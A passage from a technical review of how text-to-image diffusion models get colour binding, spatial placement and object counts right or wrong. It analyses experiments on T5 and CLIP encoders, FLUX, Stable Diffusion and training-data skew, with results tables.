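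The errors were systematic. Across a balanced set of prompts, the average horizontal offset between the two shapes should be about zero. With "the" added, the first shape was on average 34 pixels to the left of the second, in pictures 128 pixels wide. Wang, Fan and Pan found that the extra word shifts T5's vector for the second shape in a direction that resembles some of the relation parts, and the generator responds to the shift as it would to an instruction about placement. Dropping "is" from the prompts also lowered the score, to 0.608.

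They conclude that reading everything from one word makes a generator brittle. The CLIP results complicate this, because that generator also reads the relation from the second shape word, yet adding "the" made no difference to it. Perhaps CLIP's vectors change less when a filler word appears, or change in directions that don't matter for placement. The narrow training set probably also contributes to the brittleness, since a generator trained on ordinary captions would have seen "the" many times and had to learn to ignore it.

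It is unclear how far these circuits carry over to released models. Wang, Fan and Pan tried the same methods on PixArt-Sigma, a released diffusion transformer, which could place objects with any reliability for only eight of 30 object pairs. They chose the prompt it handled best, "A dog is on the left of a human", and found that most of the spatial information came from the relation word and some from the nouns. The model therefore seems to mix the two strategies, though the evidence comes from only one prompt.

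### Taking the context out of a real embedding

The toy experiment shows what a generator can learn when it gets only words and their order. A released model was trained on full embeddings and may depend on them. To test this, Spingarn and colleagues replaced the embeddings of three trained models with position-tagged bags of words and changed nothing else.

Suppose the word w is at position p in the prompt. Its new vector is

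v(w, p) = average of E(s)_p over unrelated sentences s that have w at position p

where E(s)_p is the encoder's vector for position p in sentence s. In "a red cube", the vector for "red" comes from other sentences with "red" as their second token. Whatever those sentences say about buses, dresses or wine mostly averages out. The other sentences come from two large collections of image captions. Where these had fewer than ten examples of a token, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote more. For a word that the tokenizer splits, the average includes only sentences that contain the whole word, so the pieces of "cube" don't get mixed up with pieces of other words. The unused places at the end get the vectors of an empty prompt.

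The image generator can work out the structure from word order alone only if the encoder's vectors record position. Spingarn and colleagues tested this on 230,000 tokens from captions. For each token, they found the position whose average vector was most similar to the token's own vector. With every encoder, this matched the token's exact position for most tokens.

They also built two poorer versions. One averages over all positions, which gives an ordinary bag of words, and the other also ignores which word a piece belongs to. The vision-language model Gemma-3 then compared each image with one drawn from the original embedding. The table gives the percentage of comparisons on GenEval prompts in which it preferred the original:

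| Model | Word pieces only | Words only | Words with positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 56.1 | 31.3 | 31.4 |
| FLUX.1 schnell | 47.1 | 41.0 | 26.4 |
| FLUX.2 Klein-4B | 66.5 | 56.0 | 33.1 |

Adding positions helps both FLUX models a good deal. It makes no difference to Stable Diffusion 3 on GenEval, but most of GenEval's categories, such as counting one kind of object, don't depend on word order. For Stable Diffusion 3 on ordinary COCO captions, adding positions reduced the preference for the original from 50.1% to 29.5%.

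GenEval's own automatic judge gives scores by category. In each cell, the first score is for the original embedding and the second for position-tagged words:

| Category | Stable Diffusion 3 | FLUX.1 schnell | FLUX.2 Klein-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 98.0 → 99.0 | 99.5 → 98.7 | 99.7 → 99.7 |
| Two objects | 82.6 → 77.5 | 90.4 → 88.8 | 92.7 → 58.9 |
| Counting | 54.5 → 53.2 | 67.9 → 66.2 | 83.5 → 80.5 |
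| Colour | 81.2 → 80.4 | 78.3 → 79.2 | 88.7 → 83.6 |
| Position | 27.8 → 23.8 | 31.6 → 36.3 | 62.4 → 55.8 |
| Binding | 52.0 → 49.8 | 54.8 → 55.1 | 66.8 → 49.5 |
| Overall | 66.0 → 63.9 | 70.4 → 70.7 | 82.3 → 71.3 |

Binding hardly changes for Stable Diffusion 3 (52.0 to 49.8) or FLUX.1 (54.8 to 55.1), and differences that small could easily be chance. Both generators apparently get little of their binding from the context in the vectors, although T5 and the CLIP encoders may well supply that context.

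FLUX.1 binds colours only about ten points better than guessing, whether it receives the position-tagged words or the original embedding. A generator that assigned the two colours at random would be right in about half the images that contained both objects. With the position-tagged words, FLUX.1 draws both objects in roughly 89% of images, so guessing would score about 44%, and FLUX.1 scores 55.1%. With the original embedding, guessing would score about 45%, and FLUX.1 scores 54.8%. The true margin is probably larger, because GenEval's judge wrongly rejects many good images. Still, because neither score is high, their similarity is weaker evidence that the generator can work out much of the grammar itself.

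Swapped pairs of prompts would be a cleaner test, because a generator can't do well on both prompts in a pair without using word order. Spingarn and colleagues show such pairs, including "a white box on a black box" and its reverse, and the models draw them correctly, but these are selected pictures, shown without success rates.

### What happened to FLUX.2

FLUX.2's score for drawing two objects falls from 92.7 to 58.9, and an image with a missing object can't pass the binding test, whatever its colours. The smaller fall in its binding score, from 66.8 to 49.5, may therefore come from missing objects rather than from the generator relying on its language model for binding.

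Dividing the colour-binding score by the two-object score gives a rough estimate of how often the colours are right when both objects appear. The result is 72% (66.8/92.7) with the original embedding and 84% (49.5/58.9) with position-tagged words. The two categories use different prompts, so the higher figure doesn't prove that binding improved, but it does suggest that the main loss was in getting both objects into the picture. It isn't clear why, since the position prompts also need two objects and their score fell by only 6.6 points.

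FLUX.2 places objects much better than FLUX.1. Most of the improvement must come from the generator, its training, or better vectors for single words, rather than from the new language model encoder's reading of the whole sentence. Without any context in its vectors, FLUX.2 still scores 55.8 on position, compared with 31.6 for FLUX.1 with its full embedding. That 24.2-point gain is about four-fifths of the 30.8-point gain FLUX.2 achieves with context.

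### Independent evidence from FLUX.1

The result for FLUX.1 fits what *Follow the Flow* found by generating images with the same model from the vectors for one item at a time. For "a green dog", the vector for "dog" produces a dog with no sign of green. If FLUX.1 gets nothing about "green" from that vector, removing that context doesn't hurt its images, and the model has to connect "green" with "dog" itself.

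This seems to contradict the toy experiment, where the generator got information about colour and placement from T5's vector for the second shape. Both used T5-XXL, so the difference is probably in the generators. T5's vector for a noun contains a little information about its neighbours, and a generator trained on only two shapes and eight relations is likely to learn to use it. FLUX.1 was trained on captions of every kind, where the adjective's own vector is a more dependable source.

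The context that a word's vector absorbs isn't always useful. In "a pool by a table", the vector for "pool" comes to represent a pool table, and in a prompt with a zebra beside a bus station, the zebra turns into a zebra crossing. Averaging over unrelated sentences should remove such errors, which may be one reason Gemma-3 sometimes selected the image from the stripped embedding, in 18.4% of GenEval comparisons for FLUX.1 and 26.5% for Stable Diffusion 3. Some of those selections will reflect ordinary variation between two images of the same prompt.

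*Follow the Flow* also found that many tokens can be removed. The tokenizer splits "pelican" into "pe", "lic" and "an", and only "lic" produces a pelican on its own. Removing tokens like "pe" and "an" left 98% of the correct pictures correct and reduced the overall failure rate from 16.5% to 13%.

### Where the equivalence breaks down

Spingarn and colleagues describe the results as "on par" with full embeddings, and mostly report a non-inferiority rate, the share of comparisons in which the judge, Gemma-3, did not prefer the original. This measure is generous because it includes ties, and Gemma-3 was instructed to call a tie if both images were poor. On DrawBench, FLUX.1 with position-tagged words has a non-inferiority rate of 56%, but the original won about twice as often as it lost (44.1% to 21.0%). For FLUX.2 on GenEval, the original won more than ten times as often as it lost (33.1%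 to 3.1%).

People were more forgiving than Gemma-3. Spingarn and colleagues asked 25 people whether one image fitted the prompt significantly better than the other:

| | No clear difference | Original better | Position-tagged words better |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrawBench, people | 63% | 20% | 16% |
| DrawBench, Gemma-3 | 43% | 30% | 27% |
| GenEval, people | 60% | 25% | 14% |
| GenEval, Gemma-3 | 47% | 40% | 13% |

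Gemma-3 agreed with people 61% of the time on DrawBench and 62% on GenEval, less than people agreed with each other (67% and 73%). The study covers 30 prompts from each benchmark. If the GenEval prompts were split among the three models as the DrawBench prompts were, each model had about ten, too few to show whether people noticed the losses in FLUX.2.

Written text is a clear exception. On DrawBench prompts for pictures containing words, the non-inferiority rate was between 24% and 37%. An encoder gives a word a different vector when it is in quotation marks. Averaging removes that difference, so the generator's input no longer shows whether to write the word or draw what it names.

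Long prompts are another exception. On DPG-Bench, a set of 1,065 dense descriptions, the rates were:

| Embedding | Stable Diffusion 3 | FLUX.1 schnell | FLUX.2 Klein-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word pieces only | 9.2% | 10.7% | 7.1% |
| Words only | 16.6% | 19.4% | 13.8% |
| Words with positions | 47.2% | 57.0% | 41.5% |

Positions matter far more on long prompts than on short ones, as expected, because a long description has many more ways to attach adjectives to the wrong nouns. But positions are no longer enough. The judge preferred the original in 43% of comparisons for FLUX.1 and in 58.5% for FLUX.2.

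Spingarn and colleagues report that these prompts average 408 words. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* reports an average of 82 tokens for the same number of prompts from the same benchmark, so 408 is probably the number of characters. Few image captions are even 80 tokens long, so many of the averages for later positions must rest on about ten sentences that Claude wrote. Part of the loss may therefore come from poorer averages rather than missing context.

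### What the attention maps add

Spingarn and colleagues also looked inside FLUX.1 for signs that the generator works out the sentence. For "a photo of a green backpack left to a yellow suitcase", they mapped which parts of the picture attend to "green". The attention starts out spread over the whole picture and settles on the backpack as denoising proceeds. They take this as proof that the generator decodes the language internally.

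The maps are compatible with that but don't establish it. Once the backpack has started to turn green, its region might attend to "green" because of how it already looks. Attention to a word can also have little effect on the picture. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* examined Qwen-Image, whose language-model encoder adds a few fixed formatting tokens after the prompt. On GenEval prompts, 76% of the attention from the image to the text goes to these tokens, although they contain almost nothing about the prompt when they leave the encoder. Replacing them with their average over 100 other prompts left the object essentially unchanged in most pictures.

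The formatting tokens acquire their content inside the generator. In the first layer, the meaning of the prompt's words passes into the image. In the second, the object's identity passes from the image into the formatting tokens, and later layers use those tokens instead of the words. The attention heads that focus most on the prompt's own words mattered little. Removing a quarter of all heads, starting with those, lowered the GenEval score by only 1.4 points, though the heads were removed only in the later denoising steps.

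This is better evidence than attention maps that a diffusion transformer itself reorganises the text, because it comes from changing the tokens and heads and observing the result. But it concerns which object to draw, and we can infer little from it about which colour goes with which object.

### Do older generators depend more on the encoder?

Spingarn and colleagues got very different results when they repeated the test on two U-Net models. On DrawBench, the non-inferiority rate was 0.2% for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 4% for SDXL. They conclude that U-Nets depend heavily on the encoder to interpret language, whereas diffusion transformers can interpret it directly.

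Attention gives the image generator a plausible way to work out the structure. *DreamRenderer* (2025) describes how joint attention in FLUX updates the text vectors as well as the image, so the generator can add information about "red" to the vector for "cube" even if the encoder never combined them. A U-Net uses the same fixed text vectors in every layer, so it has to do all the combining on the image side. This is harder but evidently possible, since the toy transformers with random vectors did it using cross-attention to fixed text.

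The U-Nets failed too badly for the loss of sentence structure to be the only cause. A generator that had lost only the structure would still draw a cube and a sphere and get the colours right some of the time. FLUX.2 scored 31% on DrawBench when given just a bag of word pieces, with no sentence structure. The U-Nets' pictures were unrelated to the prompts and looked much alike whatever the prompt was, so these models seem to have been unable to read even the individual words.

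Unfamiliar input would explain that. The repair experiments showed that in Stable Diffusion v1 the end marker and the padding after it carry much of the prompt's content. Spingarn and colleagues fill the padding with vectors from an empty prompt. If Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL depend on the padding in the same way, most of their input looks like a blank prompt. Stable Diffusion 3 is better prepared because its training blanked each text encoder almost half the time.

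A U-Net trained on context-free vectors doesn't fail in this way. When Wang, Ge and colleagues trained the Stable Diffusion 2 U-Net on Mistral's raw word vectors, which contain no information about context or word order, it did badly but still scored 0.499 on scenes.

Spingarn and colleagues removed some of these differences in a controlled comparison. They trained a U-Net and a diffusion transformer, each with 30 million parameters, on the same 10,000 pictures, each 32 pixels wide and showing two coloured shapes. Both models received full T5-XXL embeddings during training. When position-tagged words replaced these embeddings after training, the transformer had a non-inferiority rate of 67.56% and the U-Net 26.27%.

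Here the encoder and the data are the same, so the gap has to come from the generators or from how well each had learned the task. The U-Net also did far better than the released ones, which supports the idea that their near-total failure had other causes. But each generator is compared only with its own pictures from full embeddings. A generator that often fails with full embeddings has less room to get worse, and the rates alone don't show how often either one drew the scene correctly.

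Both generators were trained on full embeddings and received the stripped ones only in the test, so the experiment measures how well each handles a change in its input. A U-Net might still learn to use word order if it were trained on position-tagged words from the start. Nobody has yet given a U-Net the random vectors with positions that worked for the transformers.

Transformers don't reliably tolerate such changes either. The transformer that Wang, Fan and Pan trained on T5 lost more than a third of its relation accuracy because of a change involving the word "the", a much smaller disturbance than replacing every vector in the prompt. FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 were trained on far more varied captions, which may explain as much of their robustness as the switch from a U-Net to a transformer does.

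## Why do models put objects in the wrong place?

A small generator can learn to draw "red square above blue circle" from only word vectors and their order, so a released model's placement errors may not come from its text encoder. The training data could also cause these errors if the captions seldom describe where things are, or if the photographs nearly always show the same objects in the same arrangement.

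### Drawing both objects and placing them

The first systematic tests date from 2022. In *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation*, Conwell and Ullman (2022) used DALL-E 2 to generate 18 images for each of 75 short prompts. The prompts covered eight physical relations, such as "in", "on" and "under", and seven that involve an agent, such as "touching" and "helping". On average, the 169 participants judged that 22% of the images matched their prompts, with 17% for physical relations and 28% for those involving an agent.

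The results varied widely within a single relation. People accepted 87% of the images for "a child touching a bowl" and 11% for "a monkey touching an iguana". DALL-E 2 also drew "a spoon in a cup" easily but not "a cup on a spoon". Conwell and Ullman infer that the model had trained on many images of spoons in cups and had not learned what "in" or "on" means.

These percentages don't show what went wrong in the rejected images. The cup may have been in the wrong place, or there may have been no cup. Gokhale, Palangi and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Spatial Reasoning Abilities of Text-to-Image Generative Models*, separated the two failures with a measure called VISOR. Their 25,280 prompts combine 80 everyday objects with "left", "right", "above" and "below", and every pair appears in both orders. An object detector finds the two objects, and a rule compares their centres. The overall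 score is then a product:

P(correct image) = P(both objects drawn) × P(right place, given both drawn)

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *CoMPaSS*, later ran the same test on FLUX.1. The first figure in the FLUX.1 row comes from dividing the other two.

| Model | Both objects drawn (%) | Right place, if both drawn (%) | Correct overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLIDE | 3.4 | 59.1 | 2.0 |
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 29.9 | 63.0 | 18.8 |
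| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 47.8 | 63.2 | 30.3 |
| DALL-E 2 | 63.9 | 59.3 | 37.9 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 56.8 | 66.8 | 38.0 |

DALL-E 2's overall score is 19 times GLIDE's only because it draws both objects far more often; it places them no better. The rule checks a single axis, so a generator that chose sides at random would score 50% in the middle column. None of these models does much better than that. Even FLUX.1, which uses T5 and a diffusion transformer, scored less than four points higher than Stable Diffusion 2.1.

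The true placement rates may be somewhat higher. People agreed with the automatic placement judgement for only about three-quarters of the images, and random judging errors pull any score towards 50%. *Why Settle for Mid* (2025) also criticises comparing objects' centres as inaccurate in complex scenes.

These results no longer describe current models. Stable Diffusion 2.1 scores 0.07 for position on GenEval, while *SpatialReward* (2026) reports a score of 0.76 for Qwen-Image. But Qwen-Image averages only 0.23 on that paper's own, harder test, which includes the direction objects face, their depth and the location of written text.

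### One pair of prompts, three explanations

Suppose the prompts are "a cat on a dog" and "a dog on a cat", and photographs of cats lying on dogs are much more common than the reverse.

If the encoder loses the relation, the generator draws the same mixture of images for both prompts, and the two success rates can't total more than 100%. For example, if the cat is on top in 70% of the images, the second prompt succeeds at most 30% of the time, however long the generator trains.

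If captions rarely state relations, the encoder's vectors for the two prompts may differ, but the generator has had few examples from which to learn what the difference means. It can't learn what "on" means from a photograph captioned "best friends". The images look the same as in the previous case, but brief training on captions that state relations clearly should fix both prompts without any change to the encoder.

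If the training images are skewed, the second prompt would still fail even if every caption were perfect. A generator trained only on images with the cat on top can fit that data by putting the cat on top whenever the three words occur together, so it also needs images with the dog on top.

| Explanation | Images for the two prompts | Other pairs of objects | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The encoder loses the relation | The same mixture | Equally poor | Another encoder, or a separate signal for word order |
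| Captions rarely state relations | The same mixture | Equally poor | Clear captions, with the same encoder |
| The images are skewed | Mostly a cat on top | Good if photographs show both arrangements | Images of the rare arrangement |

The VISOR results limit how much the third explanation, skewed photographs, can account for. A fork is about as likely to be on the left of a carrot as on the right, so skewed photographs should cause more errors with "above" and "below" than with "left" and "right". But Stable Diffusion placed objects about equally well on both axes, at 62% to 64% for each of the four relations. Gokhale and colleagues did find better placement for objects that often appear together in COCO's photographs, which suggests that familiarity matters, but how often two objects appear together doesn't show which one usually goes where.

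### Does the encoder keep the relation?

Zhang and colleagues tested several encoders without drawing anything. They took 6,320 prompts of the form "a cat to the left of a dog" and wrote three variants of each:

- The same scene in other words: "a dog to the right of a cat".
- The opposite relation: "a cat to the right of a dog".
- The objects swapped: "a dog to the left of a cat".

They then checked which variant's embedding was most similar to the original's. An encoder that represented the layout should choose the first.

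| Encoder | Same scene (%) | Opposite relation (%) | Objects swapped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L | 0.02 | 80.5 | 19.5 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H | 0 | 95.8 | 4.2 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-bigG | 0.03 | 96.0 | 4.0 |
| T5-XXL | 4.8 | 75.6 | 19.6 |

The test Zhang and colleagues used can't establish their conclusion that these encoders don't sufficiently preserve spatial relationships. Choosing at random would give the right answer a third of the time, so scores near zero must come from a consistent preference, most likely for similar wording. The correct variant changes both the relation word and the order of the objects, while each wrong one changes only one of them, so an encoder that retained every detail of the sentence could still fail.

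The table is evidence against a strict bag of words, which would choose the swapped prompt every time. These encoders chose it in at most a fifth of cases. *Getting it Right* (Chatterjee, Ben Melech Stan and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of the swap directly on about 37,000 sentences. CLIP's pooled embeddings for "an airplane above an apple" and its reverse have a cosine similarity of about 0.92, so they are close but not identical.

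A probe is a better test of what the vectors contain. In *Skews in the Phenomenon Space Hinder Generalization in Text-to-Image Generation*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to read a noun's positional role from the text vectors. With T5, the classifiers were almost perfect on new examples, although T5 had failed the similarity test 95% of the time. With CLIP, they learned their training examples but failed on new ones. This is evidence against CLIP, but it doesn't prove that the relation is missing, since the small transformer that Wang, Fan and Pan trained on CLIP's token embeddings got 76% of relations right.

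### On, under, left and right in CLIP's matching

CLIP has even more trouble when it has to match a relation to a photograph. The What'sUp benchmark, from *What's "up" with vision-language models?* (Kamath, Hessel and Chang, 2023), uses photographs of household objects in four positions, such as a mug on, under, to the left of and to the right of a table. In half the sets, "in front of" and "behind" replace "on" and "under". For each photograph, CLIP has to choose between four captions that differ only in the preposition.

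| | Correct caption (%) |
|---|---|
| People | 100 |
| NegCLIP | 34.4 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 31.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 26.1 |
| Guessing | 25.0 |

CLIP seems to connect prepositions only weakly with what is in the picture, because losing word order can't explain scores this low. If a model encoded what the prepositions meant but ignored the order of the nouns, it couldn't distinguish "a mug on a table" from "a mug under a table" when shown a mug on a table, because it would treat the second caption the same as "a table under a mug". It could still rule out left and right, as the toy generator without word order did, and would be correct half the time, much more often than CLIP is.

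Some of the weakness is in the image encoder. Kamath and colleagues took the image vector for a mug on a table, subtracted the one for a mug under a table and added the one for a bowl under a table. If the encoder represented the difference between "on" and "under" consistently, the result should be closest to the vector for a bowl on a table. This happened in only 9% of cases, averaged over four versions of CLIP, compared with 61% when they did the same with colours.

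### Captions that don't say where things are

Spatial words are rare in the captions that models learn from. Kamath and colleagues found common spatial prepositions in only 0.2% of the captions in LAION-2B, a large collection of images and text from the web. Chatterjee and colleagues counted individual words in a LAION sample and found "left" in 0.27% of captions and "below" in 0.05%. Some of those uses don't help a model learn placement, because "left" may mean the viewer's left or that of the person in the picture, and "right" may mean "correct", as in "the right choice".

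To test whether this matters, Chatterjee and colleagues instructed a vision-language model to describe where things were in new captions for about six million images. In the resulting dataset, SPRIGHT, 24% of the captions for LAION images include the word "left". They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 13,500 of the images, using the spatial caption half the time and an ordinary one otherwise. In a second experiment, they fine-tuned on only 444 images, each with more than 18 objects.

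| | T2I-CompBench spatial score | Both objects drawn (%) | Right place, if both drawn (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.151 | 47.8 | 63.2 |
| Fine-tuned on 13,500 images | 0.184 | 53.6 | 67.2 |
| Fine-tuned on 444 crowded images | 0.213 | 60.7 | 71.2 |

Both versions improved, but better placement accounts for less than half of the gain. With 444 images, the share of fully correct images rose from 30.3% to 43.2%. If placement accuracy had stayed at 63.2%, the increase in images containing both objects would alone have raised the fully correct share to 38.4%.

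The fine-tuning also changed CLIP's text encoder, so these gains don't distinguish the first explanation from the second. A smaller comparison comes closer to distinguishing them. Training on long spatial captions raised the score from 0.151 to only 0.161 with the text encoder frozen, but to 0.178 when the encoder was trained as well. Short captions lowered the score in both cases.

The choice of images mattered more than either. Training on 444 images with fewer than six objects gave 0.131, though these images also had spatial captions. But SPRIGHT's captions are a weak test of the caption explanation, because when people checked some of the sentences, they judged only about two-thirds correct.

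### Objects that always take the same place

Chang and colleagues studied skewed images by changing the training set and keeping the type of text encoder fixed. They describe a dataset by two properties. It is complete if every object appears in every position, and balanced if each object appears in each position equally often. With two positions, an object that is on top in a share p of its images has a balance of

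−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 for an even split, 0.47 if the object is on top 90% of the time, and 0 if it never moves.

They measured both properties separately for images and for captions. The results for images and captions can differ, because "a cat on top of a dog" and "a dog at the bottom of a cat" describe the same picture. A cat could be the subject of half the captions that mention it and still be on top in every image.

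In the first experiment, U-Nets with T5-small as the encoder learned to stack two icons, then were tested on pairs they had not seen. With complete and balanced images, they reached perfect accuracy for every vocabulary size from 30 to 90 icons. With incomplete images, they never reached perfect accuracy, and they stayed below 50% for small vocabularies. Skewed captions mostly just slowed learning.

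The second experiment used What'sUp photographs of 15 objects placed side by side. The number of possible combinations in the training set stayed roughly constant, but accuracy on new pairs ranged from 10% to 49%. It was highest with fully balanced images and lowest with a set in which every object appeared on both sides, but unevenly. The most common error was drawing the right objects in reversed order.

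The encoder can't explain these differences, because it was the same type throughout. A skewed set of training images can therefore cause reversed placements on its own, at least in generators trained from scratch on a few hundred photographs. More objects made generalisation easier in every condition, so a released model with a vocabulary of thousands may be less affected.

Chang and colleagues also found a fault in the generator. Their attempts failed until they gave the U-Net a signal for where each part of the image was. They report that most open-source diffusion code leaves this signal out.

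### Better data with a frozen encoder

Zhang and colleagues ran the experiment that best separates the explanations. They searched COCO's photographs for pairs of objects with an unmistakable spatial relation, requiring the two to be different kinds of object, fairly large, close together, similar in size and mostly not overlapping. Only 28,028 of about 2.5 million pairs qualified. They used templates to write captions for these pairs, then trained the generators on them while keeping the text encoders frozen.

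A second change, called TENOR, adds a signal for each token's position to every attention layer that connects text and image. It gives the generator word order directly, whatever the encoder has done with it. The table shows the scores for position on GenEval:

| | Original | New data | New data and TENOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.04 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

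For FLUX.1, the new data account for almost all of the gain. A generator that always drew both objects but chose their sides at random could score at most 0.50, so FLUX.1 must use word order to score 0.56, and it can get word order only from its frozen encoders' vectors. This contradicts Zhang and colleagues' conclusion from their similarity test, at least for the encoders in FLUX.1. With TENOR, FLUX.1 reached 0.56 after training on only 500 images. Because that is so few, the training probably taught FLUX.1 to use information it was already receiving.

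The evidence on CLIP is less clear. Lucky guesses could produce a higher score than Stable Diffusion 1.5's 0.39, and TENOR then adds another 0.15, compared with 0.04 for FLUX.1. CLIP may pass on word order in a form that is harder to use. But Zhang and colleagues also supervised the attention maps when they trained the U-Nets, so the two rows aren't strictly comparable.

With both changes, the VISOR score for placement rose to 93% in both models, from 61% and 67%. VISOR tests every pair in both orders, so a model that always drew the usual arrangement would be right only half the time. These models also drew most of the unusual arrangements correctly, after training on everyday photographs. This suggests that errors with "left", "right", "above" and "below" come mainly from unclear captions rather than skewed images. Some of the improvement may come from practice, since the training and test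 prompts use the same 80 objects and similar wording. But it carried over to prompts with three objects, where the share of FLUX.1's images that were fully correct rose from 13% to 31%.

"A dog on a cat" is harder than any of these. The filter for overlapping objects would reject most photographs of one animal lying on another, and VISOR accepts any image in which the dog is higher than the cat. To draw the prompt properly, a generator must get right how the two bodies touch and what posture each takes, and it has few photographs to learn that from. Skewed training images probably remain a large part of the problem for relations that involve contact.

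## Why do models draw the wrong number of objects?

Captions rarely give exact numbers above six. For larger groups, people tend to write "many" or "a group of". In *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten*, Paiss, Ephrat and colleagues (2023) searched 400 million web images for captions whose number word matched the number of objects found by an automatic detector. They found more than 158,000 images for "two" and about 100 for "ten". Whichever of a model's networks is responsible for the number, it is therefore trained on many examples of "two" and very few of "ten".

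### How accuracy falls

In *Evaluating Numerical Reasoning in Text-to-Image Models*, Kajić, Wiles and colleagues (2024) had people count the objects in images from 12 models. Most of the 1,386 prompts in their benchmark, GeckoNum, specify an exact number of things, such as "7 kangaroos". Five people counted the objects in each image without seeing the prompt, and the most common answer became the image's count.

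DALL·E 3 did best on exact-number prompts, drawing the right number of objects 45.2% of the time, compared with 20.3% for Stable Diffusion 1.5. On the simplest prompts, DALL·E 3's accuracy fell by 18 percentage points from one object to two, another 9 from two to three, and another 23 from three to four. All 12 models tended to draw too many objects. According to Google's report *Imagen 3* (2024), the model of that name beat DALL·E 3 by 12 points on exact numbers.

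Guo, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models Cannot Count, and Prompt Refinement Cannot Help*, extended the range to 15 objects and tested 15 models, including Imagen 3. Each model drew four images per prompt and passed if at least one image had the right number of objects.

| Objects requested | Prompts with a correct image among four |
|---|---|
| 1–5 | About 60% to 80%, depending on the model |
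| 6–10 | About 10% to 30% |
| 11–15 | No more than 10% for 12 of the 15 models |

Counting a prompt as a success when at least one of four images is right makes the models look more accurate than they are. If each image independently has a chance p of being right, the success rate is 1 − (1 − p)⁴, so a 10% success rate means each image has a 2.6% chance of being right.

On the other hand, Guo and colleagues wrote all their numbers as digits, which many models handle badly. In GeckoNum, 10 of the 12 models did better with "four" than with "4". For numbers up to four, Stable Diffusion 3 was right 70.0% of the time with words and 50.6% with digits, so its generator can evidently draw these numbers more often than it does from digits. Either the encoder's vector for "4" is less informative than its vector for "four", or the generator hasn't learned to use it. Both are plausible because Paiss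 and colleagues found that digits in captions mostly refer to things like dates and addresses.

Guo and colleagues also tried to make large numbers easier by splitting them up, as in "3 times 4 watermelons" instead of "12 watermelons". Average success fell from 42% to 26%. Splitting the number into a sum gave 23%, describing positions gave 20%, and asking for a grid gave 34%. They conclude that counting is inherently hard for these models. But some of the new prompts no longer state the total, so a model has to do arithmetic before counting.

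Newer models do better with small numbers but still miscount, even on GenEval 2, where the numbers stop at seven.

### What CLIP knows about numbers

Paiss and colleagues tested CLIP on 540 photographs and drawings of two to ten objects, with 60 images for each number. For each image, CLIP had to choose from nine captions that differed only in the number word. The small version, ViT-B/32, chose correctly 31.67% of the time, while random guessing would score 11.1%.

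Their explanation resembles the one for word order: CLIP can usually match a photograph of five dogs to its caption without using the number. So they gave each counting image a hard negative, which they call a counterfactual caption, by changing "five dogs" to "eight dogs", for example. Then they fine-tuned CLIP with its usual loss plus

L_count = −log [ exp(u · t) / (exp(u · t) + exp(u · t′)) ]

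where u is the image vector, t the vector of the true caption and t′ the vector of the counterfactual one. Only the number word differs between the two captions, so CLIP has to use it to lower this loss.

| Fine-tuning | Correct number |
|---|---|
| None | 31.67% |
| General web data | 32.94% |
| Added counting images, without L_count | 44.26% |
| L_count, on captions with any number word | 49.81% |
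| L_count, on images whose count the detector confirmed | 75.93% |

Most of the gain required both the loss and the checked images. *CountCLIP* (2024), a small-scale replication, raised accuracy from 27.5% to 28.88% at best. It is a weak test of the method, though, because it used 2,000 counting images instead of 200,000 and batches of 5 instead of 32,768.

CLIP's poor score could mean that its text encoder loses the number, but there are other possible explanations. As with colours, the text vector might contain the number while the comparison with the image fails to use it, or the image encoder might be at fault. Whatever the cause, CLIP is a poor tool for checking counts. For four of the five image models that Kajić and colleagues checked, CLIP's similarity score did not differ significantly between images with the right number of objects and images with the wrong number.

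### Drawing with the improved encoder

Paiss and colleagues tested this more directly by training two versions of Imagen, one with the original CLIP ViT-L/14 encoder and one with their counting-trained version. They generated 12 images for each of DrawBench's 19 counting prompts and for each of 90 prompts that combine a number and a noun, such as "six dogs", then counted the objects by hand. The row for seven to ten is calculated from their other results, which is possible because each number appears in equally many prompts.

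| Prompts | Original CLIP | Counting-trained CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| DrawBench, counting | 24.12% | 40.35% |
| Two to six objects | 34.33% | 68.83% |
| Seven to ten objects | 2% | 27% |
| Two to ten objects | 20.00% | 50.18% |

The original CLIP's embeddings must contain some information about the number of objects. If its text encoder lost the number completely, the generator would receive the same input for every prompt from "two dogs" to "ten dogs", and any image it drew would be right for at most one of the nine prompts. The average success rate could not exceed 1/9, or 11.1%, yet the model scored 20.00%. For two to six objects, the limit would be 20%, and the model scored 34.33%.

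The embedding for "four" only has to differ from the one for "five", and even random vectors would differ. Counting also barely changed when Spingarn and colleagues removed the context from the embeddings, so for small numbers the number word's own vector seems to be enough. It is harder to tell whether the generator can easily distinguish these vectors and has learned how many objects to draw for each.

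The large improvement suggests that a better encoder helps with counting, but the training images could also explain it. About 3% of the training images for the Imagen model with the improved encoder came from the counting set, and it's unclear from the paper whether the baseline model also trained on them. If it didn't, the improved model had both a better encoder and millions of extra training exposures to images with accurate counts. Zhang and colleagues showed that better training pairs can greatly improve placement even when the text encoders stay frozen. Separating the two effects would require two more models, one using the original CLIP with the counting images and one using the improved CLIP without them.

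There is also evidence that changing the text vectors can correct a count without retraining the generator. *Detection-Driven Object Count Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) presents a method that draws an image, estimates how many objects it contains, adjusts the text vectors and draws again. But like the optimised embeddings for colour, the adjusted vectors can store details that no encoder could have worked out from the prompt. Using a different encoder is not enough by itself either, since Guo and colleagues point out that models with T5-type encoders also miscount.

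### From a number to separate objects

Colour is a local property, so a model can make each part of a forming car red without information about the rest of the picture, but it can't get the number of objects right that way. Whether a patch of grass should become a fourth cat depends on how many cats are forming elsewhere, and each of those has to stay separate from its neighbours.

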